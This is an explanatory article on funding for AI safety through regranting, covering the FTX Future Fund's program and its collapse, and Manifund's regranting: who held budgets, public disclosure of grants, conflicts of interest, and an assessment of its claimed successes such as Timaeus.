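# Regranting for AI safety after the FTX Future Fund: Manifund, Lightspeed Grants and SFF speculation grants

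## What did the Future Fund's regranting program do, and what ended with it?

In regranting, a donor gives several individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets, and each recommends grants from that budget without a committee. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a large regranting program in 2022. Much of the money went to AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. The program ended that November, when FTX went bankrupt. Manifund, a grantmaking website that began its own regranting program in 2023, credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model.

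Donors in this field more often rely on one of two other arrangements. In the first, a foundation employs staff to find and judge grants, as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work, does. In the second, a fund invites anyone to apply and a group of reviewers decides. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes many grants to individuals, worked this way. A former manager explained in the discussion under Manifund's announcement that the fund's managers scored each proposal and funded those whose average cleared a threshold. In both arrangements, a small team has to hear of a project and find time to look at it before funding it.

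The Future Fund had particular reason to worry about that bottleneck. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), and it had only a handful of staff. Its remit was "longtermist", meaning it backed work to improve humanity's long-term prospects, from AI safety to pandemic prevention. It drew heavily on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Regranting was one of several funding methods it set out to test.

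### How a regrant came about

The FTX Future Fund started its regranting program in late February 2022 with about twenty regrantors and expanded it to more than a hundred in early April. Some regrantors came from the staff's own networks, and others applied or were nominated through public forms. In its launch post, the fund asked for people with grant ideas that its staff would probably miss, and it favored those without easy access to money. It did not publish the regrantors' names.

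Each regrantor received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, most near the lower end, to use within about six months. Regrantors came up with grant ideas, approached potential grantees, settled the terms and judged the quality of each grant. According to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), the fund's staff would "presumptively approve" a recommendation, rather than judge its quality again, after checking for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the surrounding community. The grant also had to fit the fund's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. Grants to organizations that EA funders already routinely supported were harder to get approved, because the program was meant to fund new things. Staff usually answered within 72 hours, and the fund paid the grantee directly.

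Fast approval could determine whether someone accepted a grant. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach also had a job offer from a law firm that would not wait for his answer. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it.

The Future Fund also paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether the fund itself later backed the projects they had seeded. Active regrantors could also win larger budgets. Tying pay to the fund's later support is a sensible way to reward regrantors for backing projects early, but it also gives them a reason to choose what the staff will like, which fits poorly with a program meant to cover the staff's blind spots. Paying by volume rewards regrantors for giving more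 away. Manifund's founder later suspected that the scheme had created bad incentives and also looked bad, and Manifund started out with unpaid volunteers.

Besides its regrantors, the fund enlisted more than fifty "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form, and staff gave their recommendations some deference. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random, which could have made for a real experiment. In a comment on the June update, Parker Whitfill suggested that the fund use such randomness to measure what makes a good grantmaker. The update did not compare the two groups.

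### What regrantors had funded by June 2022

The only detailed figures come from the June update, which covers grants up to the middle of that month. In it, Beckstead and colleagues compare regranting with the fund's two other methods, an open call and grants initiated by its staff. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

| | Staff-led | Open call | Regranting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 25 | 69 | 168 |
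| Total | $73M | $27M | $31M |
| Average size | $2.9M | $390,000 | $185,000 |
| Number under $50,000 | 3 | 6 | 110 |
| Number of $500,000 or more | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| AI grants | 1 ($5M) | 15 ($5M) | 60 ($11M) |

Regrantors made almost all of the fund's small grants and 60 of its 76 grants in AI. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more came to $23 million, about three quarters of the money regrantors gave, while the 110 grants under $50,000 came to only about $2 million. The largest regrant, $5 million, went to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant on top of language models. If the fund counted that grant under AI, as its description suggests, Ought received nearly half of the AI money.

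The other AI grants were closer to what people now associate with regranting. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer program to teach up to 100 students about machine learning and its safety problems. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a survey asking AI researchers when machines would outperform humans. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for safety research, and more than twenty university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of study or research, mostly in AI safety. Some regrants had little to do with AI, such as $150,000 for a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who had directed the US government's Covid-19 vaccine program.

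More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money.

The fund had set aside more than $100 million for the program, but the public record suggests that regrantors gave away roughly a third of that. The last published figure for actual regrants is the $31 million from June. There is no final total, but the fund's public grant lists suggest it was probably not much larger. In the replies to Smith (2022), *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, Marcus Abramovitch added up the fund's public grants after the collapse and got $132.7 million for all grantmaking methods together. Staff-led grants and the open call already accounted for about $100 million of that in June. Smith suspected that the archived lists were incomplete, so the true sum may be higher.

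### The fund's own verdict

In June, regranting was the funding method the staff were "currently most excited about". They judged that they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants, and that these looked about as good as their other grants. The open call had disappointed them. It drew more than 1,700 applications, but most of the interesting ones came from people already in the field, and borderline cases took up the staff's time.

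Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar granted as the open call. The average regrant was also about half the size of the average open-call grant, so regranting took less than a quarter as much staff time per grant. The comparison somewhat overstates regranting's efficiency, because the open call's hours include reading and rejecting about 96% of applications, while regranting's hours exclude the time regrantors spent on work that staff would usually do. But much of the staff time on regranting went into designing the program, which the fund would not have had to repeat.

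In the update, Beckstead and colleagues offered the reassurance that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, even without giving the regrantor much deference. This is evidence against waste, but it also weakens the case for regranting, because it means that regrantors' judgement, as distinct from their contacts, changed the outcome for perhaps $6 million of the $31 million. Staff may not have heard of a project and still have liked it once someone pointed it out, so on this account regrantors were valuable mainly for finding projects. But eleven large grants made up most of the dollars, so the 80% figure is very weak evidence about the 110 small grants, where one would expect personal knowledge to matter most because a stranger's potential is hard to judge from outside.

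The staff's phrase "new to us" covers only what they had not known about. Other funders may have known about the same work, so the phrase doesn't show that a grant was counterfactual, meaning that the work would otherwise not have been funded, or not as soon. The LTFF was funding similar people at the time. In the comments under the June update, one of its managers invited applications from people who wanted to retrain for AI safety research, and argued that the LTFF had more capacity to assess them than many individual regrantors. It is unknown how many of the Future Fund's small grantees the LTFF would have funded.

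The fund was also grading its own program, and the full group of regrantors had been at work for only about ten weeks. It said it was "too early to tell" whether the new projects would succeed, whether the new people would stay, and whether some of the grants would look wasteful in retrospect. The staff promised a more systematic review of the process and the grants' quality after the trial ended in October, but the fund appears never to have published one. When Manifund argued for regranting in 2023, it cited a 2022 retrospective, which seems to have been the June update.

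### The collapse

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX and was the fund's main source of money, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that many committed grants would probably go unpaid.

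Some grantees had to abandon plans they had already begun. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge that October, counting on a $158,000 Future Fund grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He could not, and Reuters reported that he put his place on hold and left the next day.

People who had already received their money risked having to return it. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover, or "claw back", payments the company made before it failed, so that it can repay creditors. In the United States this is easiest for payments made in the 90 days before the filing, and the FTX estate had two years to sue. In February 2023 it asked recipients to return funds by the end of the month and warned of legal action. One bankruptcy lawyer told Reuters about receiving roughly a dozen calls from people with Future Fund grants of $100,000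 to $2 million.

The large charities mostly settled. Batycka, in *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried's fraud revelation*, reports that Effective Ventures, a British charity that housed several EA organizations, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money in a settlement. By 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than fifty nonprofits without going to court. A court-appointed examiner found that the estate had concluded the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they would bring in. But Molly, in *FTX Examiner Report*, a post on the work of Coefficient Giving's legal team, knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received demand letters anyway. The deadline for new suits passed in November 2024. According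 to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, that made most remaining grantees safe, except those the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline.

Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, described what she did with her unspent regrant in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. She had received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find and train research analysts, and had spent about 80% of it by November. She concluded that the rest was stolen money she had not earned. She emailed the FTX estate for months offering to return it, got no reply, and planned to give it to an American food charity instead.

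### The funders that remained

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had no money in FTX. It promised to honour its existing commitments but paused most new longtermist ones within days of the collapse. Its assets had fallen over the previous year and it expected many more projects to seek funding, so it said it would have to fund a smaller share of them. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited affected Future Fund grantees to apply, under the same standard as other applicants and with no guarantee of funding. Open Philanthropy had lifted the pause by 30 January 2023.

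The other main sources were the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF distributes money, largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, through a structured grant round called the S-Process. All three relied mostly on applications, as Manifund later pointed out when arguing for its own program. Someone with a half-formed project could still ask for money, but there was no longer a large group of people with budgets whose job was to find such projects and offer to fund them.

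That set of funders changed again in August 2026, when EA Funds announced that it was closing the LTFF and opened a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. The LTFF's managers wanted to spend their time on other work, and one of them wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that unusual grants, including those to individuals, had caused legal complications out of proportion to their size. Its old managers are to direct up to three quarters of the LTFF's remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round that uses the S-Process. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, are taking part, and the first round is expected to give away between $15 million and $25 million.

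## How does Manifund's regranting work, and who holds the budgets?

Manifund's program is the closest successor to the Future Fund's, and Manifund had taken Future Fund money. Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a company whose website lets people bet on future events. In 2022 the Future Fund gave $500,000 to Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit behind Manifund, for a program that let traders donate their winnings. Manifold Markets received another $1 million through a Future Fund regrant. Manifund told commenters in 2023 that this was an investment and that Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, got shares in return.

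FTX wants that money back. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that FTX sued Manifold Markets for $508,000 in 2024 and added the charity to the case in July 2025. FTX now demands at least $1,508,000, roughly what the company and the charity received together. The case was still open in September 2026. Manifund said in 2023 that it intended to pay for regrants from other sources.

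Manifund started in early 2023 with impact certificates, which let investors buy shares in a charitable project and collect a payout if a funder later awards the project a prize. The first projects needed months of work before anyone could judge them. In the meantime, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested a regranting program like the fund's and introduced Manifund to a donor. Manifund launched the program in July 2023 with about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor and the rest from EA funders.

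In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, gave the FTX Future Fund's influence on Manifund as one reason for considering Ellison for a job. Ellison had run Alameda and served a prison sentence after FTX's collapse. Manifund's rules page also credits SFF's speculation grants and Fast Grants, a program that made quick grants for Covid-19 research, as models.

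### From donor to grantee

A donor gives money to Manifold for Charity, then either chooses which regrantors will control it or lets Manifund decide. The regrantor then looks for something to fund. For example, in early 2026 Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, asked the research group Forethought to apply. Forethought studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

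Forethought posted a proposal on Manifund's site, and in February Nanda, a regrantor, gave the organization $200,000 and published the reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the program's grants, shows that four other regrantors added $165,000 that month.

Before paying out a grant, Manifund checks that it is legitimate, legal and in line with its charitable mission. Registered charities and individuals are eligible, and companies may be eligible after further checks, but political campaigns are not. Manifund reserves the right to veto any grant, though it at first promised to "strongly defer" to regrantors. Manifund then puts the money into the grantee's account on its site, and the grantee withdraws it. At launch, Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025, it could get money into a grantee's bank account within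 a week of the recommendation.

Nanda's grant was far larger than most. In the funding cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors made 146 grants averaging about $14,000, compared with an average of $185,000 at the Future Fund. Some grants were a few hundred dollars for a student or researcher to travel to a conference.

In 2023, Manifund let regrantors fund their own projects, subject to extra scrutiny. By early 2025, it allowed this only in certain circumstances and generally barred regrantors from paying their own salaries.

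### What Manifund changed

Anyone can add to a regrantor's budget on Manifund, whereas the Future Fund's regrantors spent one donor's money. This suits people who want to give to AI safety but don't know the field well enough to choose projects. Anyone can also post a project and ask for funding, so regrantors review applications as well as looking for ideas themselves. Manifund counted 60 requests in one month in 2023. The program therefore combines the Future Fund's regranting with its open call, but doesn't require central staff to read every application, as the Future Fund did.

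Manifund also has much less money. Its launch post compared its $2 million with about $100 million at the Future Fund. The Future Fund is known to have given out $31 million, which is about 15 times Manifund's $2 million. In 2023 Manifund guessed that it could productively distribute $10 million by the end of that year. By mid-2026 its regrantors had given away $5.1 million in total.

The most contested change was to make grants public. For each one, Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the amount, a description of the project and the regrantor's explanation for the grant.

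### Should regrantors be public?

Several people on the EA Forum defended the Future Fund's secrecy about its regrantors in 2022. They expected applicants to overwhelm any regrantor whose name was public. Applicants might also study a regrantor's blog to tailor a pitch that the regrantor would find hard to refuse. One commenter said they would probably have declined to be a public regrantor, because every new acquaintance might be after money. The commenter also knew a former grantmaker who had left the role partly because of the flattery.

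A public list also makes it easier to get a harmful project funded, because the applicant can approach one regrantor after another and needs only one to make a mistake. Suppose each of 14 regrantors has a 5% chance of approving a harmful project, and they judge it independently. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. A committee that funds only proposals with a high average score would be much less likely to fund it.

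Manifund should be more exposed to this problem than the Future Fund was, because all of its regrantors can see the same proposals. But outsiders can also see the proposals and object in the comments. If nobody objects, the only remaining protection is Manifund's veto.

Manifund's main argument for openness is that it makes regrantors accountable and gives them a track record, so donors can learn whom to trust. It also helps other funders. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* gives the example of Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research, which began with $8,000 from Nanda. Chen mentioned it on the EA Forum, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest.

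However, public endorsements can make support look broader than it is, because several regrantors may fund a project largely on one person's judgement. When Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, funded the research group Timaeus in 2023, two other regrantors added money partly because of Hubinger's endorsement. Regrantors also don't always explain their grants. *Where regrantors give* shows no reasoning beside some contributions, including $30,000 that Lauren Mangla gave to a research project in June 2025.

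Grantees lose some privacy. One early grant involved medical expenses, and a commenter suggested that Manifund should eventually show such details only to donors. Another pointed out that publicity harms people with common names much less than those with rare names, whom any employer can find with a search. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing except dangerous information would be private, but gave about a 30% chance of changing course within a year. The policy was still in place in 2025.

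Manifund tells people with sensitive projects to go to the LTFF, SFF or Coefficient Giving instead. These people lose the speed of regranting, and the LTFF is now closing.

Openness makes more sense for Manifund than it would have for the Future Fund, because Manifund has to persuade outside donors to trust particular people, which is difficult if nobody can see what those people have funded.

### The regrantors, year by year

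| | Money | Regrantors | Budget for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.9M | 14 at launch | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| 2024 | $1.5M planned | Mainly AI safety specialists | Unclear |
| 2025 | $2.25M raised, $2.0M granted | 10 at first, 13 in the end | $100,000 or more |
| 2026 | $2M to $5M sought | 10 to 35 planned | $50,000 to $200,000 to start |

The 2024 figure is a planned amount from Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, a funding application written early that year. Subtracting the 2025 cycle from the program's total leaves about $3.1 million for the first two rounds, close to the intended $3.4 million, so Manifund probably distributed most of the planned 2024 money.

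The first regrantors came from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, according to Manifund's 2023 *OpenPhil Grant Application*. The anonymous donor nominated those with $400,000 budgets. Manifund's team chose those with $50,000 budgets, who included Chen and Rachel Weinberg, the engineer who built the site and had just married Chen.

An anonymous commenter asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word for this. Chen answered that the two needed to make real grants to find the site's problems, and had told their main donor beforehand. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that no one would otherwise have hired her as a grantmaker, but said using the site had led to many small improvements. Another commenter thought $10,000 would have served the same purpose, which seems right if the aim was only to test software.

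More people wanted budgets than Manifund could fund. Its *What we're funding week 1* reports 15 applications in the week after launch, of which Manifund had accepted two and shortlisted four.

In 2025 Manifund announced ten regrantors. Besides Nanda, they included Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior; Joel Becker, who worked at METR, which measures what AI systems can do; and Richard Ngo, an independent researcher. Three of the ten, Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, do not appear in the list of grants for that cycle.

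### How Manifund chooses them

When choosing regrantors, Manifund looks first for taste, meaning a record of spotting good people and projects early. It compares regranting to investing in startups, where the standard advice is to bet on founders rather than ideas. It also wants regrantors to have time to talk to grantees and write up grants, ideally at least five hours a month. Managers have an advantage over researchers here because their ordinary work already brings them leads.

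The third criterion is reach. Manifund tries to cover different cities, research fields and rival AI companies so that its regrantors hear about work larger funders have not seen.

Manifund has found it difficult to recruit regrantors from outside its own networks. The first group was very concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Manifund is based, and a commenter worried that people with overlapping networks would find the same projects. One regrantor replied that living in Latin America had basically no effect on what they funded, and that diversity of knowledge mattered more. That may be true, but people often learn about opportunities through their networks. Several of the 2025 regrantors had previously received Manifund grants. This lets Manifund choose people whose work it has already seen, but it doesn't extend its network very far.

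For similar reasons, Manifund mostly did not invite professional grantmakers in 2025. They could probably find money for a good project anyway, so giving them a budget would change less. Manifund made an exception for O'Gara, who worked at Longview, an organization that advises large donors. Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000 and might not want to endorse some grants publicly.

As of 2026, Manifund wants to invite grantmakers from other funders as a general practice rather than an exception, including those at Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic. Its reason is that they too come across projects that are too small or strange for their employers to fund. This is plausible for small grants. It also means that whether a project would have been funded anyway depends more on the project than on who holds the budget.

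### Top-ups and fees

Manifund raises the budgets of regrantors who do well. In its application to Open Philanthropy, it argued that this rewards good grants, shifts authority to people who have shown good judgement, and quantifies their track record. About a month after the launch, it gave Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, a forecaster and former hedge fund manager, another $50,000 each for the grants they had initiated. The new projects among those grants had hardly begun, so Manifund was rewarding effort and promising choices rather than results.

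Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its operations. At $2 million a year, that is about $100,000, far too little to run the organization. In early 2024 Manifund sought $500,000 to fund four or five full-time staff and larger experiments over the next year. Other funders therefore have to subsidize the program. The 5% also excludes the regrantors' time.

### The 2026 appeal

For 2026, Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and top up their budgets later. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others, leaving about $1 million for top-ups and other costs.

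Manifund then published a list of 34 people it wanted as regrantors, and proposed to give each of them $50,000 if it raised $2 million. Many, but not all, had agreed. The list includes eight earlier regrantors, who have their own category, as well as founders Manifund had once funded, investors, and people who work on policy. The category for people with unusual networks contains only one person, a college student on leave. Manifund admitted that it could use more people in this category, and its argument for regranting depends most on them.

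Manifund also wants employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies, and they now have money of their own. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give can join as a fully self-funded regrantor.

In that case Manifund is acting as a payment service for wealthy donors who are willing to explain their choices in public, since no donor is delegating anything. This is useful because many donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, which usually pay only registered charities. Manifund can receive that money and pass it on to an independent researcher. It can also invest in a company or lend to it, and put any returns back in the regrantor's account.

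As of early December 2026, Manifund appears not to have announced how much it raised for the new round or whom it chose.

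## Have Manifund's regrantors found good projects that others missed?

According to Manifund, its regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects through 331 grants by July 2026. The grants are public, so anyone can compare the successes Manifund advertises with the rest, starting with the 2025 funding cycle.

When it announced that cycle, Manifund described regrants as fast, small grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to seed early-stage projects. Most of the grants were that size or smaller, and more than fifty were under $5,000. But six grants of $60,000 or more made up about a third of the money.

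The five largest recipients took about $865,000, or more than 40% of the cycle's $2.0 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and an events venue | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research, which brings newcomers into AI safety research | $115,000 | 4 |
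| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |

Lyptus and the film were new projects, though their grants were large. Forethought, Lightcone and Apart were established organizations, and they received $615,000. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) shows that it was also raising money from the public.

Some regrantors had a good reason for supporting such organizations. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla thought Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders. But Lightcone was already well known in the field, so these regrantors were filling a gap in its budget rather than discovering it. Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against people, but gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget.

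### Timaeus

Manifund argues that one early grant justifies everything its regrantors have spent. In August 2023, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave $143,000 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, who soon founded the research group Timaeus. The money paid for six months of work on developmental interpretability, which tries to understand neural networks by studying how structure forms in them during training. The team suspected that much of this structure appears in sudden changes called "phase transitions", and hoped to detect them using a mathematical theory called singular learning theory.

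Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review of past grants that Richardson wrote for Manifund, calls this the sweet spot for regranting. Donors may know that Hubinger is a good researcher, but not which junior researchers he has found promising.

However, other funders had already heard of the project. In its Manifund application, the team said it had no other funding yet but had sent similar, broader requests to SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, which ran a single funding round in 2023. Both gave it money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus through its own round and $29,400 through Lightspeed, while Manifund credits SFF with the whole $455,000. SFF also gave $20,000 to the organizers of a summit on singular learning theory, apparently the one Hoogland's team had run earlier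 that year.

The regrantors were faster, though. Timaeus named the Manifund grant as its funding when it launched in October 2023. Hoogland later said that the money let the team start months earlier and that other funders could see who was backing it and why, which Hoogland was "pretty sure" helped with SFF. Grantees have good reason to praise their first backers, but the dates support the claim about speed.

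Manifund's regrantors supplied little of the funding Timaeus needed next. According to Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the group sought another $670,000 through Manifund in 2024 and received $80,680. Austin Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over groups like Timaeus, in which regrantors agreed that a group was good but weren't sure whose budget should pay for it. Larger funders then provided more. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totaling $1,557,000 that Coefficient Giving recommended in January 2025.

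*Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to form a nonprofit called Sequent. Sequent soon changed its name to Resolution, and in July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) confirms the amount and calls it the organization's largest AI safety grant ever.

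### Did the Timaeus grant pay for the whole program?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats donations to Timaeus as if they were investments in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and compares that with what Timaeus raised in 2023:

- 20% of $160 million is $32 million.
- $32 million divided by $599,700 is about 53.
- 53 times $143,000 is about $7.6 million.

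By this calculation, the regrantors' stake in Timaeus would be worth more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date, which Manifund reports as $5.2 million.

The 20% is a guess, but it has some basis. Four of the seven founders named by Resolution came from Timaeus, and Manifund chose a share lower than four-sevenths in case Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK institute, deserved most of the credit. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as a new organization led by Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. If Timaeus's share is below about 14%, the stake is worth less than the program cost.

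Resolution may also receive less than $160 million. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives $108 million as the base grant and says the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. If only the base grant is counted, the regrantors' stake is worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the program cost.

The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a startup issues new shares to raise money, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year. If that fraction was 20%, new investors in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the original stake to 0.8³, or 51%, of its size. The stake would then be worth about $3.9 million. It would be worth more than the program cost only if the fraction sold each year was below about 12%.

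A bigger problem is that the calculation measures impact by fundraising. Resolution has only just started, and Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so the $160 million mainly reflects one funder's expectations. It also reflects how much more that funder is giving. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2024 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's method would have given a much smaller return before the merger. By Manifund's figures, Timaeus received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, less than six times what it raised in 2023.

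Manifund chose this example after it had turned out well. That matters less because the calculation compares one success with the cost of all the grants, including the failures, as venture investors do when they judge their funds. But the comparison only works if the grant caused the success, and Richardson thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have found its later funding anyway. If so, the regrantors mainly gave Timaeus a head start of several months and some protection in case SFF rejected it. That could still be worth $143,000, but it wouldn't earn the regrantors a share of the credit for everything Timaeus later achieved.

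The research is better evidence than the fundraising. Timaeus (2024) reported that the team and its collaborators had found phase transitions in a toy model and distinct stages of development in a small language model. These stages were not necessarily sudden, so the original idea needed some revision. The grant was meant to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing, and by that standard it did well.

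It is much less clear whether the approach will make AI safer. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR AI and supported Timaeus in 2024, was impressed by the team but had not studied its research in depth. He was somewhat skeptical because similarly elegant theories had explained little about real networks.

### The other successes

Manifund's 2026 appeal lists Timaeus and five other successes. Manifund chose them by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its regrants in hindsight, then taking the top five and the eighth. One entry covers two grants, one to Neuronpedia and one to Joseph Bloom.

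| Grantee | Regrants | Other funding around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Long | $7,200 in October 2023 | None known |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 in July 2023 | None before |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 in July 2023 | $52,000 from Lightspeed |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 in 2023 and 2024 | Subscriptions, but no outside funders before |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 in late 2023 | $2 million from Coefficient Giving and SFF |
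| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 in January 2024 | None declared |

Joel Becker's grant to Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, is the clearest example of a regrantor finding something others would have missed. Long had ideas for experiments on AI models but wasn't sure whether to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models. Becker thought this was "preposterous" and paid for five weeks of research so that Long didn't have to spend them applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

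ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, ran part-time on $35,000 a year. Becker believed philanthropists avoided it because they lacked expertise on China and feared the politics. Funding from Becker and Hubinger let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and several funders, including Coefficient Giving. It was early to cover DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that surprised much of the West in January 2025.

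Neuronpedia began as a game and became a set of free tools for studying the inside of AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it. The grants to Long, ChinaTalk and Neuronpedia total less than $50,000, or about 1% of what Manifund's regrantors have given.

The case is weaker for Bloom and Apollo. Bloom used the Manifund grant to release a popular software library for interpretability research, but Lightspeed supported a study under Bloom's name in the same year. Apollo already had $2 million from larger funders, and Manifund concedes that this makes the grant less exciting. Becker had given $2,500 to Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI, but Lightspeed also gave it $88,900. So in 2023, regrantors often backed the same people as SFF and Lightspeed. They sometimes did so earlier, which is valuable, but SFF and Lightspeed had not missed the projects.

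### When regrantors fund their own projects

The WMDP benchmark has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Researchers use it to test "unlearning", which means removing such knowledge from a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the $190,000 grant to pay the consultants who helped write the questions. The grant was originally for $280,000, but Manifund had only $190,000 left for regranting.

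Hendrycks was also involved in the project. Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* names two Berkeley students as research leads and includes Hendrycks's disclosure, "I will be helping advise this project." The disclosure doesn't mention the Center for AI Safety, but in *The WMDP Benchmark* the Center presents the benchmark as its own work with the company Scale AI. Perhaps the Center joined only after the grant. But when Manifund cited WMDP as a success in 2026, it credited the students and did not mention that Hendrycks had advised them.

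Hendrycks gave another $250,000 to AI Safety & Society, a publication that the Center later launched as AI Frontiers. Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety* lists Hendrycks as a member of the project's team, but Hendrycks again disclosed only an advising role. Hendrycks later became the publication's editor-in-chief. The two grants total $440,000, almost 9% of all the money Manifund's regrantors had given by July 2026.

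Gleave's disclosure about Timaeus was more informative. Gleave advised the group informally about once a month but had no authority over it. Gleave also ran the shared office where Hoogland worked, so FAR AI might earn a little money if Timaeus grew. Chen approved the grant and said that Manifund generally accepts conflicts of interest if regrantors disclose them, and that it would very likely let Gleave fund FAR AI itself.

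Some conflicts of interest are unavoidable, because regranting relies on experts who know the people they fund. Hubinger would have known less about whether to support Timaeus if he hadn't mentored Hoogland. But this doesn't justify regrants to a regrantor's own organization. As Richardson pointed out, donors who admire Hendrycks's work at the Center for AI Safety can give to it directly.

### Grants that Manifund thought were a poor fit

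Richardson's review named three grants that might not have suited regranting. One was the AI Safety & Society grant. The other two were $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to the research group Epoch AI and $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, which studies how companies manage AI risks.

The Epoch grant paid for a pilot of a new test of AI abilities. Epoch kept the details confidential, so other funders couldn't learn much from the grant. Epoch also already had money from Coefficient Giving and SFF, though Aschenbrenner replied that none of it was for this project. Richardson wondered whether Epoch and its funders therefore considered the project less valuable than Epoch's other work, and worried that AI companies could use such tests to train more capable models.

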